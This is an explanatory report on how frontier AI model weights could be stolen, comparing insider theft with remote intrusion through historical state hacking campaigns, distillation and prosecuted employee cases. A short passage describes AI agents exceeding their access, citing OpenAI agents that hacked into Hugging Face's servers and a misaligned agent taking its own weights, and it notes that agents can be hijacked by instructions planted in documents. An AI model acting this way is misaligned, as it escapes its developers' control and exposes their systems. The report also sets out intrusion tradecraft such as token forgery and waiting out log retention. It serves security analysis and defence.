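# Insider and remote-intrusion threats to frontier model weights

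## What model weights are, and the routes by which they can be stolen

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the billions of numbers it acquires in training, which together determine how it behaves. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private. Customers can send questions to a model and receive answers, but they cannot access its weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without the company. Developers and governments therefore worry about theft, especially of frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Hackers can steal weights by entering a developer's network from outside. A person with legitimate access can also take them, or help someone else, including outside hackers, to do so.

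The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. These cases are too few to show which route thieves use most, so any comparison has to rely on related evidence, such as the hacking of other targets and the prosecution of employees who took other secrets.

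### Why one copy is enough

Training a frontier model takes processing power, data and expertise. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. The weights hold the result of that training, and to use them a thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and hardware for inference (running the finished model). RAND thought that a thief might work out the architecture from the weights, and in 2024 it put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A model that takes up terabytes will not run on a home computer, so an amateur would have to rent machines. A state or a sizeable company could easily afford the running costs.

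Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid most of the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers, account monitoring and bans, operate outside the model and are not part of the weights. Anthropic recently banned users who had used its model Claude for work that could support biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on a system it oversees. If those users had been running a stolen copy, Anthropic could not have seen their activity. Other safeguards are trained into the model and remain in the stolen weights, but whoever holds the weights can modify them to remove those safeguards.

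Most of what experts know about this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on these models are "effectively meaningless". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects similar risks from stolen weights, potentially with none of the mitigations. A company that plans to publish a model can prepare it for release first, but a stolen model will not have had that preparation.

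Stealing weights also differs from stealing the methods behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term algorithmic insights for the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. These insights are scattered through code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation can reveal one. The experts in that study consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as their top concern. That ranking doesn't carry over directly to weights, because an engineer can remember a training method but not billions of numbers. To steal weights, even a trusted employee has to move a very large file through machines that colleagues may be watching.

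### Who handles the weights

RAND lists five settings in which a developer must protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public access through a programming interface, and installation at another organisation that runs the model independently. Each setting puts the weights within reach of different people. These include researchers who adjust and study the model, and infrastructure staff who maintain the training and serving machines. If a cloud provider houses those machines, some of its administrators may also have access. An inference partner, a company that runs the model for its own customers, brings its own employees within reach of the weights.

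Few of these people need to be able to copy the file. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard from a non-profit task force, lists four kinds of work whose systems need direct access to weights: training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). RAND argues that even in these areas, most uses do not require unrestricted read access to the full weights, and that a developer can require staff to use software that resists copying.

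The experts RAND interviewed disagreed especially over how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The number affects the risk from both insiders and outsiders, because each authorised person could steal the weights and has an account that an outsider could steal.

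### Insider, remote intrusion or both

The routes differ in whether anyone with legitimate access knowingly took part. An insider is a person with legitimate access who knowingly takes the weights or helps someone else take them. A remote intrusion is a theft over a network in which no insider took part. In a mixed operation, an insider helps a thief who comes in over a network.

An employee who types a password into a fake login page helps the thief unknowingly, so the attack is a remote intrusion. RAND's list of 38 attack methods likewise groups social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) with credential theft rather than human intelligence. Insider theft also requires different defences, since a hardware security key can defeat a fake login page but does not stop an employee who wants to steal.

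A bribed contractor acts knowingly, so he is an insider if he copies the weights himself, and the operation is mixed if he sells his login to hackers who do the rest. The same classification applies under blackmail, because a person who acts under threat still acts knowingly.

A spy hired under a false identity counts as an insider, although the case is less clear because access gained by fraud may not be legitimate. The employer issued the account and it works as intended, so an alarm for break-ins has nothing to detect, while a proper check of the applicant might have prevented the hire. North Korean remote workers who take technology jobs under invented names are insiders for the same reason, even though they never enter the office.

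A cloud provider's administrator who has access under a contract and knowingly copies the weights is also an insider, even though she works for another company. This definition differs from RAND's list, which puts vendors with access to information under supply-chain attacks, so any comparison of RAND's ratings with a count of insider cases has to account for the difference. If hackers break into the cloud provider and reach the weights from there without anyone's help, the theft is a remote intrusion through a supply-chain compromise, which means reaching a target through a supplier it trusts.

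AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with the accounts and tools people give them, can also be used to steal weights. If an engineer tells an agent holding the engineer's credentials to copy the weights out, the engineer is an insider using the agent as a tool. If an outsider hijacks the same agent by planting instructions in a document it reads, the theft is a remote intrusion, because no person with access knowingly helped.

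The remaining case is an AI agent that takes weights, perhaps its own, without anyone's orders. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat", though their draft does not yet contain measures specific to misaligned AI. This threat has become more plausible since OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, an event that CBS News mentions. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible security work, and modelling attacks by AI systems on the infrastructure that hosts them came fifth for cost-effectiveness. This case is better treated separately, because a test based on what a person knew cannot settle it and the historical record of insiders covers only humans.

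A few kinds of theft fall outside the division between insiders and remote intruders. RAND's list includes armed break-ins, military takeover and eavesdropping on the signals that equipment gives off, and a burglar without an accomplice is neither an insider nor a remote intruder. A more serious weakness of the division is that investigators may be unable to establish what an employee knew. In a system's logs, an intruder using a stolen account can look much the same as its rightful owner. Some thefts recorded as remote intrusions may have involved an inside helper who was never found.

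### Distillation: imitation without the file

A competitor can also imitate a model's abilities through distillation, without stealing its weights. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, define distillation as using the outputs of a parent model as training data for a student model. The distiller needs access to the parent's answers, often through ordinary-looking accounts, and must still pay to train the student. The quality of the imitation depends on the student as well as the parent. RAND's study covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" and so counts distillation among its methods of attack. Distillation is better left out of a comparison of insiders with intruders, because it needs neither and because developers fight it by monitoring accounts and queries instead of guarding a file.

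On September 8, 2026, three American agencies, the NSA (signals intelligence), the FBI and CISA (civilian cybersecurity), issued a joint advisory about distillation. It named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, over millions of interactions. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to its use for extracting restricted capabilities. They called these campaigns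 "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. China had rejected earlier claims that its developers use distillation unfairly.

Distillation probably makes stealing the weights of models already on sale less attractive, at least for a company that wants a competitive product. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) describes it as a cheap way to improve less capable models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said in April 2026 that foreign actors could use distillation campaigns to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A joint report that the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published in November likewise attributes much of China's apparent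 progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If these accounts are right, companies that use distillation have been getting a good part of what they want without stealing weights.

A model that appears to match the best models may not do so. Moonshot says that Kimi K3, its most powerful open-weight model, still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the company claims frontier-level performance in some categories. Distillation also requires querying the model, so outsiders cannot use it to copy a model that the developer has not released. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from internal use in automated research and development, more than from serving customers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that the incentives to steal such internal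 models are strong. Distillation therefore somewhat reduces the incentive to steal released models but does little to reduce the incentive to steal unreleased ones. Successfully blocking distillation might even push a determined rival back towards theft, though no public evidence settles this.

### Attackers and levels of protection

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop the attacker class with the same number.

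| Attacker class | Who belongs to it | Security level | Character of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Standard commercial products and sensible settings |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | SL2 | Industry best practice, applied everywhere |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme |
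| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of which top states can run over 100 a year | SL4 | Critical protections built into hardware, with weights encrypted even during use |
| OC5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

Thiergart and colleagues define the top class as an effort comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5, which it judged out of reach in 2024. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Protection currently varies among developers. Some have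 committed to guarding weights against crime syndicates and insiders, roughly the aim of SL3, while others have made no public commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers have also adopted the scale; *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for example, presents its scheme mainly as a way to move from SL3 to SL4.

The scale is awkward for comparing routes because its levels do not separate insider theft from remote hacking. SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a company's claim to have reached SL2 covers hackers but not staff. SL3 groups insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures overlap only in part. The classes are also cumulative, so an OC5 operation can do everything an OC3 attacker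 can, including bribery and placing a spy.

The likelihood of theft by a given route depends on the attacker and the level of protection. Comparing routes requires knowing both how often attackers try each one and how often they succeed. RAND's feasibility ratings estimate only the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. A route that usually fails can still account for most thefts if attackers try it often enough.

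## State hacking campaigns that needed no insider

Hackers working for governments have been stealing company secrets over networks for about two decades. In several of the best-documented campaigns, investigators found no sign of help from insiders. The hackers took aircraft designs, source code, emails and the keys to login systems. These campaigns are the closest evidence of how a state would steal weights from outside, because the hackers had time and money, and often wanted large files from technology companies. American companies and officials attribute most of the campaigns to China, which has rejected the accusations.

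### Designs and source code

A group that the American security company Mandiant named APT1 carried out the largest measured theft among these campaigns. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for hackers who get into a network and stay there.) The group took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months, or about 21 gigabytes a day. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) concluded, with little doubt, that the group was Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army, and counted 141 organisations in 20 industries that it had broken into since 2006.

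The group usually got in by spear phishing, which means sending an email designed to fool a particular person. Its operators opened webmail accounts in the names of their targets' colleagues and executives, and they wrote good English, including slang. One message went to Mandiant's own employees under their chief executive's name, though nobody clicked on the link. When another recipient asked whether a message was genuine, an operator replied "It's legit" within 20 minutes. Opening the attachment installed a backdoor, a program that takes commands from outside. The backdoor usually made the first connection itself, from the victim's network to the hackers' server. Firewalls are worse at stopping these outgoing connections than at blocking outsiders who try to connect in.

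Mandiant could determine when the group's access ended for 91 of the victims. That access lasted 356 days on average, and in one case four years and ten months. The operators were active only intermittently during that time, returning to collect more data. In January 2011 they broke into at least 17 new organisations, and Mandiant inferred that they were still stealing from earlier victims at the time.

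Mandiant was less sure how much the group took. The operators deleted their compressed archives after sending them, the victims' monitoring rarely recorded the theft, and by the time Mandiant arrived, ordinary use of the machines had often overwritten the traces. Some victims also cared more about securing their networks than about measuring the loss. Mandiant thought the group had probably stolen hundreds of terabytes in all, and it treated its counts as lower bounds. The 6.5-terabyte figure comes from a theft that could be measured, so larger thefts may have gone unmeasured.

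The hackers behind Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in January 2010, were interested in source code and in how people log in. This account relies mainly on the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), in which a panel of American officials and industry experts investigated a later breach. The campaign hit Google and more than two dozen other companies, including Yahoo, Adobe, Dow Chemical and Morgan Stanley. Only Google confirmed that it was a victim and publicly blamed China. It said the attackers had stolen intellectual property and accessed certain Gmail accounts.

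According to the Board, the Aurora group wanted to find the source code for account logins, the engineers who worked on it, how companies deployed their login systems, and where they kept the keys. The hackers tried to learn these things through reconnaissance, though a company might expect only its own staff to know them and a spy service might recruit an employee to find them out. Google described an attack on its corporate infrastructure without mentioning an employee's help or ruling it out. Aurora is therefore better evidence of the hackers' methods than of the campaign's scale or the absence of an insider.

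The theft of files about the C-17, a military transport aircraft made by Boeing, is better documented because investigators obtained the thieves' emails. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who ran a small aviation company with an office in Canada, admitted conspiring with two people in China from October 2008 to March 2014. American prosecutors identified the two as military officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems* describes how they divided the work. Su told the officers which people, companies and technologies to target. One officer got into company computers and emailed Su lists of the folders he could reach. Su told him which files to take, and later translated some of them and helped write reports for the army's general staff on their value. One of the lists ran to 1,467 pages, and Su sent it back with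 highlighting, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). A judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison.

The usual figure for the theft from Boeing, 630,000 files, appears in a document that investigators found. According to the document, quoted in Softpedia's *Two co-conspirators doing the hacking have not been identified*, the group entered Boeing's network in January 2010 and took 65 gigabytes of data, including 85,000 folders. The prosecutors' filing instead gives 85,000 files, possibly confusing files with folders. The Register (2014) attributed the 630,000 figure to the hackers themselves, who had a reason to exaggerate their success. Better evidence that data left Boeing comes from an FBI agent, who stated that a folder listing in the emails matched Boeing's systems "in extensive detail" (The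 Washington Times, 2014). The group was inside Boeing's network for about three years before anyone discovered the intrusion, according to a book by the journalist Jim Sciutto that OODA Loop quotes.

Su was not an insider, because he had no legitimate access to Boeing's computers. He contributed knowledge of the industry, which let the hackers pick out the files worth stealing. Kidwell writes in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, a history by the US Air Force's investigations office, that Su used his business contacts to gain insight into protected technology and "eventually unfettered entry into company files". That wording leaves open whether any contact knowingly helped, although in his admissions Su mentioned only the two partners in China.

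A more recent, stealthier campaign hit technology companies, law firms, outsourcing companies and providers of online software. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes these break-ins, which Mandiant, by then part of Google, had been investigating since March 2025. The intruders installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and went undetected for an average of 393 days.

The intruders avoided detection largely by staying on equipment that nobody was watching. Companies normally run security software on their laptops and servers, but many network appliances cannot run it, and security teams often have no full list of these appliances. The intruders installed their backdoor on them, then used legitimate credentials, probably captured by the malware, to reach the systems that manage a company's virtual servers (servers that exist as software on shared machines). In at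 least two cases they copied whole servers, including some that held passwords, and never switched the copies on, so the security software on the copies never ran. They also read the emails of developers and system administrators. In multiple cases they logged in to the company's internal code store with legitimate credentials and downloaded entire repositories.

Several of Mandiant's customers found the malware by scanning their backups. In some cases it remained only in the backups because someone had removed it from the live systems. After one victim had started investigating, the intruders installed a new copy with a timer that kept it silent for months. CyberScoop reported that the researchers did not yet fully know who the hackers were or how far the campaign reached.

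Investigators struggled to establish how the intruders got in. The intruders stayed for an average of 393 days, longer than many companies keep their logs, so the records of entry were gone. In at least one case they used a zero-day, a software flaw exploited before a fix exists. In other cases the evidence pointed to equipment at the edge of the network but did not prove that the intruders had exploited a flaw there.

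Hackers also used BRICKSTORM against F5, an American company whose BIG-IP products manage network traffic for many large organisations. Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) gives an account from unnamed people whom F5 had briefed. The hackers got in late in 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against F5's own guidelines for customers. They moved on to F5's virtual servers and then did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the people briefed called this a common tactic. Many companies delete security logs after about a year because they are expensive to keep, so if an intruder waits that long, the logs of the break-in may be gone.

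F5 discovered the intrusion on August 9, 2025, roughly twenty months after it began. It disclosed the breach in October, after the Justice Department allowed a delay, according to CyberScoop. The hackers had downloaded some of the source code for BIG-IP and information about flaws F5 had not yet fixed. Information about the flaws takes up little space, but it could help a thief break into F5's customers, who include 85% of the Fortune 500. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* says the company has no evidence of changes to its source code and that two outside firms reviewed this finding. A notice quoted in Security Affairs' *A sophisticated nation-state actor breached F5 systems, stealing BIG-IP source code* adds that F5 has no evidence of access to the source code of NGINX, another of its products. If the early logs had expired, these findings are less reliable for the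 first months of the intrusion.

### How a login system can replace a recruited employee

Spy services recruit employees for their access, but a hacker who controls the login system can get the same access without recruiting anyone.

In a large organisation, a central identity system usually checks a user once and then issues a token, a short digital pass that identifies the user to other programs. The identity system signs each token with a secret key. When the user opens a mailbox or a file store, that program checks the token's signature and, if it is valid, lets the user in without asking for the password again. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore make a token in another person's name, and every program that trusts the key will accept it. The real user has no reason to notice, because their own access still works as usual.

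In 2023 a hacking group used forged tokens to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Cyber Safety Review Board says that several sources tie it to China. The group forged the tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after that process contributed to a major outage that year. It also had no automatic alert for aging keys.

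The key should have worked only for consumer email, but because of a flaw in how some Microsoft programs checked signatures, business and government mailboxes accepted it too. The Board concluded that the key and the flaw together gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. The group used very little of this access, and Microsoft believes it held back to reduce the chance of discovery. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and kept some of them open for at least six weeks. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

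The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence, which few if any other victims had paid for. The warning was ambiguous, because the activity could have been normal and the alert had produced false alarms before. Once Microsoft understood what was happening, it cancelled the key, and the group almost immediately went back to phishing for access to the same mailboxes.

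Nobody has explained publicly how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that the most likely source was a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It later told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and in March 2024, after nine months of investigating, corrected its public statement.

Microsoft suspects that the theft of the key is connected to an earlier break-in by the same group. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a mobile networking company, and it believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's device there. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, and the engineer connected with the compromised device. The group captured one of the engineer's tokens and used it to log in to Microsoft as that engineer. Between April and August 2021 it looked through documents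 about identity systems and how Microsoft managed its cloud. The engineer unknowingly gave the group as much access as a recruited spy might have. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this break-in led to the theft of the key.

Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 both to the group behind Operation Aurora and to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA. The thieves took the secret keys behind SecurID, a login device with tens of millions of users. If these links are right, the same people or their close associates had been pursuing login systems for about fourteen years by the time they read the State Department's email.

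### How a supplier can replace a recruited employee

Companies also trust suppliers to provide software, manage their machines, or store their data. A hacker who takes over a supplier can exploit whichever connection exists. In the SolarWinds campaign, which came to light in December 2020, Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an update to network-management software, and customers installed the update themselves. In Cloud Hopper, Chinese hackers broke into companies that run other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach the clients. Salt Typhoon, a group that American officials also tie to China, broke into telephone companies and gained access to customers' communications without having to hack their phones.

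The thefts of source code described above may have had a similar purpose. Yoder and colleagues think the BRICKSTORM intruders could use software providers and outsourcing companies to reach their customers, and could use stolen data to develop new zero-days. The Cyber Safety Review Board mentions another break-in at Microsoft, which the company disclosed in January 2024. Hackers whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and links to Russia reached sensitive corporate email, source code repositories and internal systems. Two states had separately got into the corporate network of one of the world's largest cloud providers within three years.

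An AI developer can be attacked through the makers of its security and network equipment, as well as through its cloud provider and inference partners. A hacker who controls one of these suppliers starts from a position the developer already trusts, but doesn't automatically have access to the weights. A compromised network appliance doesn't hold them, and a cloud provider can design its systems so that its own administrators cannot read customers' data.

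### Could an insider have helped after all?

None of these investigations could prove that no employee helped. The strength of the evidence varies a good deal from one campaign to another.

| Campaign | Way in | Time inside | What the hackers took | Case against an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT1 | Usually spear phishing | 356 days on average | 6.5 terabytes from one victim | Strong: the same methods worked on 141 victims |
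| Su Bin and the C-17 | Hacking by two officers in China | About three years | 65 gigabytes, by the hackers' own count | Fairly strong: the emails and admissions describe the hacking |
| BRICKSTORM | Mostly unknown; one zero-day | 393 days on average | Code repositories and emails | Moderate: many entry records had expired |
| F5 | F5 software exposed to the internet | About twenty months | Some source code and details of unfixed flaws | Moderate: the account of the entry comes from unnamed people |
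| Storm-0558 | Forged tokens | At least six weeks in some mailboxes | About 60,000 emails from one department | Strong for the mailboxes, weak for the theft of the key |

There are good reasons to suspect that insiders helped in some of these campaigns. Even complete logs may not distinguish a stolen account from its owner, and many logs are gone after a year. An insider could have supplied the first password in some of the BRICKSTORM cases, and the surviving evidence might look the same. China also recruits people. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, targeted American aviation companies and recruited employees to travel to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Su Bin's partners were hacking the same industry. A state that uses both methods could combine them, and a victim might discover only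 the hacking.

The suspicion is hard to reconcile with the evidence on APT1, though. The group would have needed accomplices in a large share of the 141 organisations it breached, and in many of the 17 new ones it breached in a single month. Over two years, Mandiant also recorded 1,905 logins to the servers from which the group ran its attacks, and more than 97% came from Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to use Chinese. APT1 could have had an occasional accomplice, but the campaign clearly didn't depend on one.

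The BRICKSTORM intruders also captured passwords from login pages, searched scripts and password stores for more, and copied servers to read them. An administrator working for them could have handed over much of this. They mostly copied servers between 1:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. Working hours are weak evidence because hackers can fake them, but these hours fit a remote team better than an employee in the United States. This evidence doesn't rule out an insider who only helped the hackers get in, but they could also have done that with a phishing email or through an unpatched appliance.

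Suspicion of an insider is more reasonable in the case of Microsoft's signing key, because few people should have had access to it and nobody has found evidence of how it was taken. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it and that the hackers had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Microsoft's internal investigation found no evidence of a malicious insider, and the company told the Board that it considered one unlikely. This is some evidence against an insider, but Microsoft had already published one mistaken account of the theft, and it cannot have much evidence about who took the key if it does not know how or when the key was taken. The safest reading is that the group read the mailboxes without an insider's help and obtained the key by unknown means.

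### From source code to model weights

State hackers would probably be patient in pursuing model weights too. In both the APT1 and BRICKSTORM campaigns, intruders stayed in the average victim's network for about a year. (The two averages, twelve years apart, don't show a trend, because they cover different groups of victims and only intrusions that were eventually found.) Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so an intruder who stayed in a developer's network for a year would probably be there when several finished training, and could wait for a good one. Developers therefore can't rely on their models becoming outdated before a thief can steal them.

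APT1 took 6.5 terabytes from a single victim, which is comparable to the size of a model whose weights take up terabytes. Most of the other thefts were far smaller. The whole C-17 haul, at 65 gigabytes, was about a hundredth of that size. APT1 also had ten months to move its data out of a network where such transfers were rarely detected. A developer that limits and monitors its outgoing traffic would be a harder target, so APT1's theft is evidence only that a state can take that much from a poorly monitored company.

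Attacks on login systems and suppliers are probably the most worrying part of the record for AI developers. If an engineer can read the weights from a work computer, some system must authorise that access, and a hacker who forges a token in the engineer's name can get the same access. Reducing the number of authorised people doesn't help much if hackers control the system that authenticates them. The BRICKSTORM intruders read developers' and administrators' email, and the Aurora group looked for the engineers behind particular code. The same research would help a thief find the few people at an AI company who can read its weights.

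In other respects, weights may be harder to steal than anything these hackers took. Many employees open source code, aircraft manuals and email every day, so an intruder can reach them through any of a large number of accounts. Kidwell notes that much of what Su's group took was not classified. At a developer that restricts access properly, an intruder could not copy the weights from most employee accounts and would need a particular account or machine. Su Bin's expertise would matter less, however, because anyone who breaks into an AI developer knows that the weights are the most valuable file, whereas the hackers at Boeing had to choose among hundreds of thousands of files.

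Isolating the network would make a bigger difference. The backdoors in these campaigns depended on an outside connection, which the hackers used to send commands and take out data. Without one, the hackers would need a person or a device to carry the data out, and none of the campaigns described here is known to have used either. The campaigns are therefore weak evidence about the isolated networks of RAND's SL5, but stronger evidence about the machines that serve a model to customers, which are exempt from that isolation.

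None of these campaigns involved a very large file that only a few people could read, which is what a well-protected set of weights would be, so direct comparison is difficult. The large thefts involved data that many people could read. The closely guarded secrets, Microsoft's signing key and the keys behind SecurID, were so small that a thief could have carried either out unnoticed. If hundreds of a developer's employees can copy its weights, the thefts of source code are a good guide to the risk. If only a handful can, and only through software that resists copying, a thief would have to get past controls like those around a signing key and then also move terabytes of data.

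The victims' mistakes make the evidence harder to interpret, because a more careful company might have kept these hackers out. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the Microsoft intrusion was preventable and that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. F5 hadn't followed its own advice. But Microsoft is a very large company with long experience of state hackers, and F5 sells security products. AI developers are mostly younger and change their systems quickly, so it would be optimistic to assume that they make fewer mistakes of this kind.

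Late discovery would also do more harm if the stolen material were model weights. Microsoft could cancel the stolen key, which stopped the forged tokens from working. F5 could fix the flaws the hackers had read about and send customers new software, though it could not get its source code back. A developer that finds an intruder after 393 days can close the entry point but cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights.

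## Employees and contractors who took technology or spied on their employers

An employee starts with the access that the hackers in those campaigns spent months trying to get. In recent years prosecutors and companies have accused technology workers of using such access to steal secrets or spy. Three of the employers, Google, OpenAI and xAI, develop frontier models, but no evidence has emerged that anyone took a frontier model's weights. Juries convicted two of the employees described here, Linwei Ding and Ahmad Abouammo. Most of what is public about the others is allegation.

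### Chip and data-centre secrets from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about the data centres where Google trains AI models. From May 2022 to about April 2023, he copied such documents to a personal account on Google's cloud service. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets in them covered Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a network card that connects them. A rival could use this material to build better machines for training AI models, but it would still have to train its own model.

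Accounts differ on how much the former Google engineer took. The Justice Department says more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, says about 14,000 pages, of which only 105 held trade secrets, but it may be confusing pages with documents. Even 14,000 pages, at a generous megabyte each, come to only 14 gigabytes, while a large model's weights can take up terabytes.

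Around June 2022, soon after Ding started copying Google's files, he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. "We just need to replicate and upgrade it," he wrote in a Zhisuan document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, and that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge several times to make him appear to be at the office.

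According to the original indictment of March 2024, Ding avoided detection at first by copying the contents of documents into new files before uploading them. Google noticed a later upload, which he made from China in December 2023. He told the company's investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Within a week he had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer. Google searched his earlier activity only at the end of December, after it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. That was about nineteen months after the first upload, longer than the average BRICKSTORM intruder stayed hidden.

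In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of this and kept the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme and promised to help China reach computing power "on par with the international level". But he applied in late 2023, and the timing seems to have mattered because the judge's question was what Ding intended while he was copying the files.

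Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On September 1 Judge Chhabria gave Ding 12 months less a day, still above the guideline range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". In his August ruling he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing. In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

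For nearly seven months, Ding's case was the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Unless a higher court changes the result, it now counts as theft for private gain. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents. The jury didn't accept that as a defence, but if it is true, many other people could have carried out the same theft.

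### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, is accused of planting a recording device at OpenAI. He joined the company in July 2025 and worked as an engineer on its platform for AI agents. On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room used by executives. The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries at most five years in prison.

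Prosecutors allege that he used two AI tools to plan this. He used his wife's account to ask a chatbot about building and encrypting a recorder. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, he used the other, a tool for OpenAI staff, to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He also asked about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met outside partners. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* adds that some of his queries concerned meetings with HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state AI company.

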